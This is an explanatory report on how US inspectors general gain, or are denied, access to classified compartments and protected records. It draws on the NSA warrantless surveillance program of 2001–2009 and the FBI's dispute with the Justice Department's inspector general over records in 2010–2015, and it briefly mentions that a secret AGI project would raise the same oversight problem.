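# Inspector General Access to Special Access Programs and Compartmented Intelligence

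## How inspectors general gain access, and three ways secrecy blocks them

An inspector general (IG) heads an office inside a US federal agency, called the Office of Inspector General (OIG), that audits and investigates the agency. The IG reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Most IGs work under the Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act), which gives them a right to see "all records" of the agency they oversee. In secret programs, by contrast, nobody sees anything until someone in charge grants access. Since 2001 these two rules have conflicted over surveillance, FBI files, weapons programs and, most recently, the work of the Department of Homeland Security. They would probably conflict again if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level) inside a secret project. An IG would be one of the few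 people outside the project with a legal claim to see its records.

### What an inspector general does

The Congressional Research Service, in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), traces the office of inspector general (IG) to a State Department post that Congress created in 1959. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and a House committee wanted to put all of the department's auditors and investigators under one official who ran no programs. Congress created that post in 1976, and it became the lasting model for the office. Two years later, the IG Act created 12 more IGs. The Senate committee behind the bill reasoned that an official who both runs a program and controls its auditors has a conflict of interest.

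By July 2026 there were 70 statutory IGs, 63 of them under the IG Act. The other seven, including the IGs of the CIA and of the intelligence community as a whole, have their own statutes.

Inspectors general conduct audits, inspections, and investigations, each of which requires different access. An audit usually covers a whole program and has to meet the strictest standards of evidence. An inspection is narrower and might cover one facility. An investigation is about a person and can end in an indictment or a firing. The Department of Veterans Affairs IG has used all three to examine waiting times. It audited a regional network of hospitals, inspected one hospital, and investigated employees who had allegedly manipulated the numbers. An auditor wants a program's complete files, while an investigator may want only a few emails, without the suspect's friends finding out.

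In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on 'All' Means 'All'*, Brian (2015), director of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that IGs "wear two hats", one for their agency and one for Congress. Within the agency, the IG reports to the head and works under that person's "general supervision", although the head generally may not stop an audit or investigation. For Congress, the IG writes a summary of the office's work twice a year. The agency head may add comments but must pass the summary to the relevant committees unaltered. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems there is a faster report, the seven-day letter, which the head must also forward to Congress unaltered, within seven calendar days. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires an IG who recommends a correction to send the document containing the recommendation to the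 congressional committees of jurisdiction.

### The right to "all records"

Section 6(a)(1) of the original Act authorized each IG to have "access to all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations, or other material" that were available to the agency and related to programs or operations within the IG's responsibility. The clause had no exception for classified material. The Department of Justice (2015), in a legal opinion about its own IG, accepted that the clause also requires the agency to provide such records on request.

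Congress did not give IGs a way to compel federal agencies to hand over documents. An IG can subpoena a contractor or a bank, and a federal district court can enforce the subpoena, but to get documents from a federal agency the IG must use "procedures other than subpoenas". That restriction was already in the U.S. Code (1994) and remains in section 406 of *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, which now contains the access clause. Congress kept the restriction in 2016, when it added the word "timely" to the access clause and made the IG's access prevail over any other statute that does not expressly name the IG and limit that access. For ordinary records, "timely" is the only deadline, and section 406 contains no penalty for an official who refuses.

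The right of access is broad, but it depends heavily on cooperation. Paul Light, a scholar of the IG system, told the same Senate committee in 2015 that Congress had knowingly made its choice about sensitive material. According to Light (2015), Congress considered IGs themselves responsible for protecting such information, even at the Justice Department, and did not intend an agency head's supervision to limit their access. About two weeks earlier, Justice Department lawyers had interpreted the legislative history the opposite way.

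### Clearance, need to know and read-in

A security clearance records a judgment that a person is fit to handle information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. To see a particular document, the person must also have a need to know, which is a finding that their official duties require that information. Agencies further restrict information on some subjects by putting it in a compartment, open only to people approved for that subject, whatever clearance they hold. The agency formally admits a cleared person to a compartment through a read-in, or indoctrination, which is usually a briefing and a signed agreement.

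The Defense Department sets up many of its compartments as special access programs (SAPs), which have safeguards and access rules beyond those normal for their classification level. The department's instruction *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets the access rules for the whole department, including its OIG. Someone who already has access to the program must nominate the candidate. The candidate needs a current clearance at the right level and an acceptable background investigation (or enrollment in continuous vetting), must accept the possibility of a random polygraph, and must sign an indoctrination and non-disclosure agreement. An official called the access approval authority then decides whether to grant access.

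An outsider cannot simply apply for access, because the nomination comes from inside. For the SAPs that the department shares most sparingly, which it calls Strategic Enabler SAPs, the program's own manager can be the approval authority. The person who runs the program may then be deciding whether the person auditing it needs to know about it, which looks a lot like the conflict of interest that led Congress to create IGs. For staff of other federal agencies, the decision goes up to the Deputy Secretary of Defense or the director of the department's central SAP office.

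SAPs are also nested, with each umbrella containing compartments that may contain sub-compartments. Access at one level normally includes access to everything beneath it, but the director of the central office can make exceptions. An inspector who has been read in to an umbrella could therefore still lack access to part of it.

The department sorts SAPs by how much it admits about them:

- An acknowledged SAP is one whose existence the department will confirm, while keeping details such as its technologies and techniques classified.
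- An unacknowledged SAP is one whose existence officials may not confirm to anyone without authorization.
- A waived SAP is an unacknowledged SAP that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the standard form of reporting to Congress, after finding that such reporting would harm national security.

Congress still oversees waived programs, but through a much smaller group. On each defense and intelligence committee, only the chair, the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), the staff directors and one security manager are authorized to have access. Anyone else in Congress needs approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense.

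The intelligence community's equivalent of the SAP is the controlled access program. These programs come under the Director of National Intelligence, who has a separate central office for them. The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence coordinates with that office so that the two systems do not use the same names.

### Records that other statutes protect

Congress has restricted some information to protect privacy or the criminal process. These restrictions are separate from classification, so a Top Secret clearance does not satisfy them. Three kinds of restricted information caused most of the access problems at the Justice Department.

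Grand jury material is the record of matters occurring before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. The secrecy keeps suspects from learning that prosecutors are closing in, lets witnesses talk more freely, and spares the reputation of people whom the jury never charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure bars prosecutors and certain others from disclosing it, with exceptions, and a court can punish a knowing violation as contempt. (Congress enacted Rule 6(e) itself, so lawyers treat it as a statute.)

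Wiretap material consists of private conversations and messages that investigators have intercepted. Title III, the federal wiretap statute, allows the interception but limits who may receive the results, because a wiretap captures what everyone on the line says, including people who are not suspected of anything. An officer who passes the material to someone not allowed to receive it risks discipline, a civil suit and sometimes prosecution.

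The third kind is consumer credit information that the FBI obtains with a national security letter, a written demand it can issue in a counterterrorism or intelligence investigation without first going to a judge. Under section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the FBI can use these letters to learn where a person banks, lives and works. The person usually does not know about the request, and limits on sharing the information are one of the few protections they have. A breach can lead to civil damages for the person and discipline for the employee responsible.

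In each case the penalty falls on the official who hands the material over. An FBI lawyer who hesitates to give wiretap transcripts to an IG may be obstructing oversight, but may also be hesitating because the law restricting disclosure carries sanctions and the law granting IGs access does not.

### The three barriers

Put together, these rules can stop an inspector in three different ways, and a different person can lift each one.

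A statutory barrier exists when another law forbids the agency to disclose the record. Only Congress can remove it permanently. Until then, lawyers decide whether the other law applies to an IG. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, has the highest authority among them. The barrier has been much weaker since 2016 and now mainly affects grand jury material. When an IG outside the Justice Department asks for this material, the agency head must notify the Attorney General immediately, and the Attorney General has 15 days to decide. The Attorney General must grant access unless disclosure would be likely to cause one of five listed harms, including interference with an ongoing prosecution and "a serious threat to national security". The Justice Department's own IG is exempt from this procedure.

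The read-in barrier can keep an inspector out even when no law forbids access, because the program's owner can refuse or delay admission. The decision belongs to the access approval authority and, above that official, to the Deputy Secretary of Defense or the equivalent in other agencies. It may never look like a refusal, since it can take the form of a nomination that nobody submits or a finding that the inspector has no need to know.

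Congress gave certain agency heads the power to veto an IG's inquiry. When it extended the IG Act to the Justice Department in 1988, it put the IG under the Attorney General's direction for any audit or investigation that requires access to specified kinds of sensitive information, such as information about undercover operations, ongoing criminal cases and matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Attorney General may prohibit such an inquiry but must give the IG written reasons, and a copy goes to committees of Congress. Brian lists the Secretaries of Defense, the Treasury and Homeland Security and the Postal Service's governors as having similar powers.

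That trail may be one reason vetoes are rare. Brian found that Attorneys General had seldom used theirs. She worried more that even an unused veto could make an IG timid, and her example is David Laufman, whom the President nominated as Defense Department IG in 2006. Laufman told senators that the Secretary's special powers obliged the IG to consult the Pentagon before issuing a report on sensitive national security matters. Senator Carl Levin opposed his nomination because of that answer.

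The Justice Department's OIG drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same provision. It argued that because Congress wrote an exacting procedure for one named official to deny access, nobody lower down, such as the FBI, has that power. This reading of the Act is attractive, but it leaves the read-in barrier in place, because a program manager who never submits a nomination blocks access without claiming any power to deny it.

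### One request, three refusals

Suppose an auditor with a Top Secret clearance in the Defense Department's OIG is checking payments to an aircraft contractor. Some of the money belongs to an unacknowledged SAP and does not match any recorded contract. The auditor asks the contracting office for the file.

The auditor has a clear legal right to that file, because it is a record the department holds about a departmental program. But the auditor has not been read in, and the contracting officer is not allowed to confirm to an unauthorized person that the program exists. The auditor may therefore find it hard to tell a refusal from a missing file. If nobody else in the OIG has access either, the auditor needs a nomination from somebody inside a program whose name the auditor does not know, followed by a decision that may rest with the program's manager. The auditor could legally subpoena the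 contractor, but the contractor's employees have also signed non-disclosure agreements and would probably refer the auditor back to the same office.

Suppose the OIG's leadership raises this with the Secretary's staff, and after some months the auditor signs the indoctrination agreement and gains access to the file. The auditor then learns that prosecutors are presenting evidence about the contractor's billing to a grand jury, and that military investigators helping them hold transcripts of the testimony. Being read in to the SAP doesn't give the auditor access to the transcripts, because Rule 6(e) protects them on separate grounds. The request goes to the Secretary and then to the Attorney General, who has 15 days to decide and may well refuse while the case is active. The Attorney General must explain a refusal to congressional committees within 30 days of notifying the Secretary, and the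 IG may also send those committees comments.

The auditor can continue without the transcripts, since the contract file alone shows a good deal. The Secretary of Defense then prohibits the audit on national security grounds. The auditor's clearance, read-in, and perhaps even approval from the Attorney General no longer matter, because the prohibition applies to the inquiry itself.

An auditor is unlikely to face all three obstacles, but the order is realistic. The read-in comes first because without it the inspector may not learn enough to encounter the other two.

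### What a refused inspector can do

An IG's first remedy is to go to the agency head. Under the U.S. Code, an IG who judges that someone has unreasonably refused a request must report the circumstances to the head without delay, and has a right of "direct and prompt access" to the head. This makes sense when the refusal comes from a bureau chief or a cautious lawyer and the head would rather avoid a dispute. It is less useful when the head is behind the refusal, because the IG must then appeal to the person responsible for it.

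IGs who are denied access can next turn to Congress. The acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency used a seven-day letter in an access dispute in 2019, and the EPA Office of Inspector General (2019) published it with a memorandum asserting an unqualified right to timely access. In August 2014, 47 IGs, nearly two-thirds of those under the IG Act, wrote jointly to Congress about restrictions at the Justice Department, the EPA and the Peace Corps. At a hearing on the letter, a member of the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee called it unprecedented.

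Such pressure can work, but slowly, even when no classified program is involved. In 2013 the Peace Corps' general counsel issued an opinion limiting the IG's access to certain reports of sexual assault, although Congress had ordered the IG to review how the agency handled those reports. Kathy Buller, the IG, later said that getting them took two years of discussions, two congressional hearings, bad press, a hold on the nomination of the agency's director and, finally, a signed memorandum of understanding.

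An IG shut out of an unacknowledged SAP would have a harder time using any of this. The IG couldn't rely on bad press, because the program's existence is secret. If the program is also waived, the IG could discuss its details with only a handful of people on each committee.

No federal IG appears to have sued its own agency for records. IGs cannot subpoena federal agencies, so a judge would have no subpoena to enforce. The Justice Department also conducts most litigation for federal agencies, so the lawyers who would usually represent an IG would be representing the agency being sued. An opinion piece in the Daily Torch (2014) proposed that Congress let IGs sue when an agency misses a deadline for producing documents, which assumes that they don't already have that right. An opinion piece is weak authority for a legal point, but the assumption fits the text of section 406, which gives IGs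 the courts' help in obtaining records from everyone except federal agencies.

A recent Baltimore case shows the missing power in use. In January 2026 the city government cut off Inspector General Isabel Mercedes Cumming's access to city databases, having already begun to treat her requests like public records requests from any citizen. She sued. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the city charter lets the IG issue subpoenas and enforce them independently, according to WMAR-2 News' *Baltimore OIG lawsuit survives dismissal as judge rejects city's legal arguments*. In September the judge ordered the city to restore her access and hand over the material. The city's lawyers had wanted to screen employees' emails for privileged information first, but the judge held that Cumming should be able to get records without revealing whom she was investigating, as CBS News reported in *Judge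 rejects Baltimore's emergency request to block inspector general's access to records* (2026). The mayor appealed, and an appellate court briefly paused the order. A year after her first request, Cumming announced that she had the subpoenaed records, according to WMAR-2 News' *Baltimore Inspector General obtains records previously allegedly shielded by mayor*.

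## The warrantless surveillance program: inspectors kept out of a compartment, 2001 to 2009

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some Americans' international calls and emails without a court order. The program ran for more than five years. For the first ten months, the White House kept the NSA's IG out of it. The Justice Department certified the program's legality from the first day, but its IG did not open a review until late 2006.

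Much of what the public knows about this episode comes from the inspectors general who eventually gained access, above all from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that report and a much longer classified one the same year. The government released the classified report, with redactions, in April 2015, after The New York Times sued for it.

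### Who decided on read-ins

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Bush's authorization bypassed that court. The NSA could intercept an international call or email if it had reasonable grounds to think one party belonged to al-Qa'ida or an affiliated group. It could also collect metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom, without the contents. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days. The NSA gave the program the cover name Stellar Wind.

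Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, could decide on his own to read in operational staff from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and he later delegated that decision to the program's manager. He needed White House approval to read in anyone else. According to the classified report, that group included members of Congress, judges of the FISA court and the NSA's IG. Alberto Gonzales, White House Counsel and later Attorney General, told the Justice Department's OIG that Bush wanted a "close hold" and personally decided every request to read in someone without an operational role.

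So the NSA's own inspector general needed the same permission as a senator. The White House apparently regarded anyone who did oversight as an outsider, even an agency employee.

The five IGs left the total number of people read in out of their unclassified report, but they gave figures for particular offices, and the contrast is large. After the first authorization, Hayden gathered 80 to 90 people in an NSA conference room and explained what the President had approved. At the Justice Department, leaving aside the FBI, three people had access before May 2003:

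- John Ashcroft, the Attorney General, who entered the program on the day he certified it.
- John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), who wrote the legal opinions.
- James Baker, who ran the office that prepared FISA applications. He got in only after he came upon "strange, unattributed" language that pointed to something he didn't know about.

Ashcroft asked the White House to read in his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, but did not get approval for either. Thompson was one of only two department officials who could legally approve FISA applications. He left in August 2003 without officially learning that some of those applications contained information from the program. The presiding judge was the only member of the FISA court with access until January 2006.

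### Ten months without the NSA's inspector general

The NSA's general counsel had access from the first day, and one of his deputies did most of the oversight until the agency read in its IG in August 2002. The general counsel told the five IGs that the President would not allow the NSA's IG to be read in any earlier. Hayden did not recall the reason, but he thought it would have been inappropriate to clear the IG while nobody knew how long the program would last and its operations had not stabilized. By that August, he and the general counsel wanted regular oversight, and Hayden remembered having to "make a case" for it to the White House.

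Hayden's explanation has some support, since the first authorization lasted 30 days and NSA leaders had plans to shut everything down if Bush didn't renew it. But mistakes are also likely in a new program with improvised procedures, and the NSA made some. Early on, analysts three times searched the metadata for contacts of people who did not fit the terms of the authorization, for example because they had no known link to international terrorism.

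Other IGs had to wait too. ODNI's oversight staff did not get timely access, and its IG concluded that this limited their oversight of the program. In November 2006, eleven months after the New York Times revealed part of the program, Justice Department IG Glenn Fine announced that he would review the department's role. He did so after the White House agreed to clear his staff.

No agency head needed to use a veto to keep the inspectors general out. The NSA's IG had a weak legal claim to access anyway, because Congress did not bring that office under the IG Act until 2010. Fine did work under the Act, which gave him a right to "all records", but not reading him into the program had the same effect as a veto, without the written reasons a veto requires.

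### The refusal of 2006

One refusal did become public, involving an office with less protection than an IG has. In early 2006, several House Democrats asked for an investigation of the Justice Department lawyers who had approved the program. The request reached the department's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which handles allegations that department lawyers committed misconduct when giving legal advice.

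OPR asked for clearances to the program, and the White House refused. In May 2006, OPR's head, Marshall Jarrett, wrote to Representative Maurice Hinchey that the office could not investigate without the clearances and had closed its inquiry. That July, the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Gonzales about the refusal. He testified that the President made all decisions about non-operational access. The five IGs later quoted this testimony.

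In internal memos that the department gave to Congress, Jarrett complained that a large team of lawyers and agents had promptly received the same clearances to find out who had leaked the program to the Times. This makes the refusal hard to explain as ordinary caution. If the department could safely clear that team, a handful of ethics lawyers would have added little risk, although they would have read the legal opinions critically.

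OPR got its clearances in November 2007, soon after Michael Mukasey became Attorney General, and reopened the inquiry. It was still unfinished when the IGs published their joint report in July 2009.

OPR has a weaker legal position than an IG. The Attorney General appoints its head and can direct its work. No statute gives it a right to all of the department's records or to report directly to Congress, so the refusal probably broke no access law. An IG refused in the same way could have cited the IG Act and written to the oversight committees. Those options may have helped Fine, whose staff gained access about a year before OPR's. But the President's control over read-ins hindered both offices, and Fine's stronger legal position did not get him access while the program was secret.

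### What the NSA's inspector general found

After it gained access to the program, the NSA's OIG carried out three investigations of specific incidents and ten broader reviews. It found no intentional misuse. Most of the problems it did find were typical of a program run in a hurry by a small group.

In May 2004 the NSA inspector general's office reported that the program still lacked clear written procedures for collecting, processing and sharing material, creating an undue risk that staff would accidentally break the rules. In another report it recommended formal written delegations of authority so that staff would know what the President had authorized. In 2005 it compared the phone numbers and email addresses approved for interception with those the NSA was intercepting, and found discrepancies. Some targets had not been removed when they should have been, others had never been added,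 and at least one was on the list because of a typing error. The NSA had been managing the list by email.

In a more reassuring review in 2006, the OIG drew a random sample of the domestic targets and found a valid justification for every target in the sample. It concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of all such targets were linked to al-Qa'ida, its associates or international terrorist threats inside the country. This calculation required access to the individual files. Without it, the NSA's leaders could have offered only their own assurances.

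The OIG also made the program more secure. In September 2004 it reported that Stellar Wind was particularly vulnerable to exposure because so many organizations took part and its manager had no overall approach to physical and operational security. The NSA then freed the program's security officer from other duties. Each additional read-in raises the risk of a leak, which is the usual argument for keeping IGs out, but reading in the OIG seems to have lowered that risk on balance.

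The secrecy still limited what the OIG's work could achieve. Executive orders require intelligence agencies to report possibly unlawful activity to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board. Because the Board's members were not cleared for the program, the NSA's leaders sent notices of violations to the President through his Counsel, according to the classified report. For much of that time the Counsel was Gonzales, who certified the program's legality in March 2004.

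Congress saw the OIG's reports late. The May 2004 report reached the Senate intelligence committee in May 2006 and the House committee in January 2008. Several others reached them at about the same times, with redactions the White House had requested.

### Congress orders a joint review

By 2008 the program had ended, and the FISA court had taken over supervision of the parts that continued. In Title III of the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008, Congress gave the IGs of all the intelligence agencies that had taken part one year to complete a comprehensive review.

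The review had to cover all the facts needed to describe how the program began, how it worked and what it produced, as well as dealings with private companies and the FISA court. Congress also made the access limits themselves a subject of the review by listing "access to legal reviews of the Program" as a topic. The IGs had to report to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses, and part of the report had to be unclassified. Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to process the IG staffs' security clearances as quickly as possible.

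The five IGs conducted about 200 interviews, read the presidential authorizations and OLC's memos, and delivered their report on time. But the 2008 review is a weaker precedent for opening a secret program than it looks. The press had already exposed Stellar Wind, the last authorization had expired, and the IGs of the NSA and the Justice Department already had access to the program. The executive branch had little left to protect by resisting, and Bush signed the Act.

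Even then, Ashcroft, Yoo, former CIA director George Tenet, the President's former chief of staff Andrew Card and the Vice President's counsel David Addington declined the IGs' interview requests or did not respond. An IG's ordinary subpoena power covers documents but not testimony. As a result, the Justice Department's OIG never found out how Yoo came to handle the program or how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more read-ins.

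### One lawyer's opinion

The most serious findings concern the program's legal review. OLC normally puts its opinions through peer review, and the head of the office is supposed to know about all of them. Yoo wrote his opinions on the program alone. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, was never read into the program and learned from the press that Yoo had worked on it.

Yoo finished the first opinion that directly addressed the program on 2 November 2001, about a month after Ashcroft had certified it. He argued that FISA could not restrict the President's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not mention FISA's wartime provision, which allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war and suggests that Congress meant to regulate wartime surveillance. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading Supreme Court case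 on what a President may do against the will of Congress, and described some of the program's activities inaccurately.

These problems came to light after Yoo left in 2003 and the White House read in two more lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, the new head of OLC. By March 2004 they had concluded that parts of the program had no legal basis. What followed was a remarkable week:

- On 10 March, Gonzales and Card went to the hospital where Ashcroft lay in intensive care and asked him to sign the renewal. He refused, and said that his deputy, James Comey, was now acting in his place.
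- On 11 March, Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's signature instead of the Attorney General's.
- On 12 March, FBI director Robert Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the program. He and several senior Justice Department officials, including Comey, were considering resignation.
- On 17 March, Bush agreed to modify some activities and to stop others.

Two months later, Ashcroft wrote that he had been certifying the program based on a misimpression of some of its activities. Although he had access throughout, he had no second lawyer to tell him that the first one's description was wrong.

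The Justice Department's OIG called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". It concluded that the strict access controls undermined the department's ability to do its legal work early in the program, and that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed.

The sequence of events can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of Yoo himself, because the lawyers changed at the same time as their number. The NSA's experience is also a reason for caution. Three of its lawyers were in the compartment within a week of the first authorization, and all of them concluded that it was lawful. But they wrote no formal opinion, partly because Attorney General Ashcroft had already certified the program, and his signature also reassured Hayden. The NSA was relying on Ashcroft, who was relying on Yoo. Reading in more people at the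 NSA did little to change that, because nobody with access had the job of checking Yoo's work.

Gonzales told the OIG that the Attorney General's approval would have political value if Congress or an IG ever reviewed the program, so the White House had evidently considered such a review while it was keeping the reviewers out.

The access limits caused problems outside OLC too. Baker had to ask his staff to change FISA applications without telling them why, and some cases moved to other lawyers because the first ones did not want to sign. The presiding judge of the FISA court asked unsuccessfully for more of her colleagues to be read in. No prosecutor with terrorism cases had access until mid-2004, so the department lacked the people best placed to judge whether it had to disclose any of the program's material to defendants. CIA officials complained that too many senior managers and too few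 working analysts had access for the agency to make full use of the program's reports.

### The argument for presidential control

Bush's lawyers drew on an existing idea that a President decides who sees secrets. The main authority for it is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of past criminal convictions, and then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court ruled five to three that the Board could not second-guess the Navy's decision on his clearance.

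Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion went further than the case required. He wrote that the President, as commander in chief, has authority to control access to national security information, and that this authority "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Executive branch lawyers rely on that sentence to argue that if the Constitution makes the President responsible for military secrets, he must be able to decide whom to trust with them, and that neither a court nor Congress is well placed to predict who can be trusted. On this view, because an IG is the President's subordinate within his own branch, a statute that forces him to read in an IG would replace his judgment with that of Congress.

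Presidents of both parties have used versions of this argument. Under Bill Clinton, OLC concluded in 1996 that Congress could not authorize lower-ranking officials to give it classified information without their superiors' approval. In 2003 Bush applied the idea to an IG. When he signed the law creating an IG for the American occupation authority in Iraq, he declared that this IG must refrain from any audit that required access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, unless the Secretary of Defense made an exception.

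### The reply that Congress may regulate access

The reply begins with what *Egan* decided. The case was about whether a statute on federal employment gave the Board power to review clearances, and the statute did not mention them. No law ordered the Navy to admit Egan to anything. Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress sometimes may. (Defenders of presidential control can answer that this phrase is about review by courts, so it is thinner support than it first appears.)

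A presidential power can be subject to limits set by Congress even if Congress didn't grant it. The President needs no statute to classify a document, but that doesn't mean he may ignore a statute about classified documents. In *Youngstown*, the case that Yoo left out, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, and that he then prevails only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter. Congress has military powers of its own, including the power to make rules for the armed forces.

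Congress has also regulated secrets for a long time. Since 1946 it has controlled information about the design of nuclear weapons by statute. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court remarked that Congress could set its own classification procedures, subject to whatever limits executive privilege might impose. The next year Congress overrode President Gerald Ford's veto to let judges examine whether documents withheld under the Freedom of Information Act are properly classified.

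The conflict is milder for an IG than for a congressional committee because the information stays within the executive branch, but some conflict remains because IGs also report to Congress. The reply seems stronger for a general rule, such as a right of access for a confirmed IG with a proper clearance, than for a law forcing a President to admit a particular person whom he has a specific reason to distrust. A statute could therefore let the President refuse a named individual but require him to accept a substitute.

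### What the courts have left open

No court appears to have ruled on a statute that orders the executive branch to read in an inspector general. The closest cases involve people other than inspectors general, and judges have mostly avoided the constitutional question.

In 1988 a federal district judge struck down a law that restricted the secrecy agreements the government could make its employees sign, ruling that Congress had intruded on the President's control of classified information. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989) and told the lower court to look first for a way to resolve the case without deciding the constitutional issue.

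In a later case, Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity with an office in Oregon, sued over surveillance that it believed the NSA had carried out under Stellar Wind. In January 2009, Judge Vaughn Walker ordered the government to arrange clearances for the charity's lawyers, relying on a section of FISA that lets a judge disclose surveillance material to a target's lawyers under certain conditions. The government found the lawyers suitable for clearances but would not find that they had a need to know, and Walker did not compel it to. He ruled for the charity in 2010 on public evidence, but an appeals court reversed him two years later because the government was immune from the suit.

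In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the same section of FISA does not displace the government's privilege to withhold state secrets in court. The Court based its ruling on its interpretation of the statute, so it did not decide whether Congress could override the privilege by saying so clearly. It also did not address officials inside the executive branch, such as IGs. For now, disputes within that branch go to OLC, whose lawyers work for the President.

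## The FBI and the Justice Department's inspector general, 2010 to 2015

In 2010 the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, began withholding records that it had given the department's inspector general for years. It relied on the statutes that protect grand jury, wiretap and credit records, so the dispute this time was over the statutory barrier rather than clearances or read-ins.

### Before 2010

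The Justice Department's OIG did not always have authority over the FBI. In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (2015), Michael Horowitz, who became IG in April 2012, told the Senate Judiciary Committee how that authority grew. Attorney General Janet Reno let the OIG oversee two of the department's law enforcement agencies, her successor John Ashcroft extended its oversight to all of them, and Congress wrote the change into law in 2003. Horowitz argued that Reno, Ashcroft and Congress must all have expected the OIG to see grand jury and wiretap records, since an inspector can hardly review law enforcement without them.

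For years the FBI acted as if it agreed. When the OIG reviewed the case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, it had direct access to the bureau's information without going through lawyers. According to Brian, the OIG also used grand jury material and other sensitive records to examine how the FBI had obtained reporters' phone records and why the department had fired several U.S. Attorneys. In 1998 and 1999, two federal judges accepted the department's own argument that OIG lawyers could receive grand jury material.

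In 2010, although no law or regulation had changed, FBI lawyers began to argue that the OIG had no legal right to the three kinds of protected records. They went on to list about ten more categories that might be off limits, including medical records, juvenile court records, attorney-client communications and anything covered by a non-disclosure agreement. The non-disclosure category could have been the most damaging, because an agency might have put a record out of its IG's reach by signing an agreement about it.

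It is unclear why the FBI changed its mind. Eric Lichtblau pointed out in a New York Times article, which senators reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2015), that the objections followed a series of scathing reports by the previous IG, Glenn Fine, on the bureau's abuses in counterterrorism. Horowitz noted the same sequence but said he was not alleging malice. The lawyers also had to consider the penalties for wrongful disclosure, but those don't explain all the objections. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also withheld records because they contained personally identifiable information, and dropped that objection once Horowitz took it to their leaders.

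### Lawyers between the inspectors and the files

The FBI began sending every OIG request through its Office of General Counsel. Horowitz described the results at a hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Access to Justice* (2014). He said that his staff felt like civil litigants, waiting while the other side's lawyers decided what to hand over, and that they sometimes learned from witnesses about documents the FBI had not produced. In one audit, an FBI employee was ready to give the OIG an organizational chart but first had to send it to the lawyers, which took weeks. The DEA supplied a chart with the names whited out, although the auditors wanted it partly to find out whom to interview.

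Protected records were a small part of what the OIG requested, but the FBI had to review the emails to find them, which delayed the rest of the material.

The OIG was reviewing how the department had used its power to detain material witnesses in terrorism cases. This power lets the government hold someone to secure that person's testimony. FBI lawyers went through the documents page by page and blacked out whatever they considered grand jury material. What remained was of so little use that the review stalled.

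The OIG eventually counted 14 investigations that restricted access had hindered. The table gives the delays that Horowitz, his office or Lichtblau documented for some of them.

| Review | Records in dispute | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material witnesses in terrorism cases | Grand jury and wiretap material | Almost a year for the grand jury material |
| Fast and Furious, a gun-trafficking investigation by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | Grand jury and wiretap material | "Significant", length not given |
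| The FBI's national security letters | Credit information | Length not given |
| Sexual misconduct in the department's law enforcement agencies | Personally identifiable information | Months |
| Fatal drug raids in Honduras involving DEA agents | Senior officials' emails | More than 11 months |
| The FBI's decisions on security clearances | Emails that the FBI wanted to screen | Requested in September 2014, still incomplete in June 2015 |
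| The FBI's use of phone records collected by the NSA | Emails that the FBI wanted to screen | Requested in October 2014, still incomplete in June 2015 |

The Honduras case may not belong with the others, because an unnamed senior department official told Lichtblau that the DEA's culture was to blame, not the new legal restrictions. The delay over the NSA phone records was especially badly timed. The law authorizing their collection was due to expire in June 2015, and an independent review would have been most useful to Congress before then.

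### Permission from the people under review

In 2011 the department adopted a workaround. When the FBI decided that it could not legally give the OIG a requested record, it sent the record to the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General. If that official found that the OIG's review would help them do their own job, they ordered the FBI to produce the record.

For grand jury material, the argument rested on Rule 6(e), which lets a government lawyer share the material with other government staff whose help the lawyer needs to enforce federal criminal law. The Attorney General is such a lawyer, whose job includes supervising the department's criminal work, and an IG's report on that work can help with that. On this reasoning, the inspectors could see the records because they legally counted as assisting the Attorney General.

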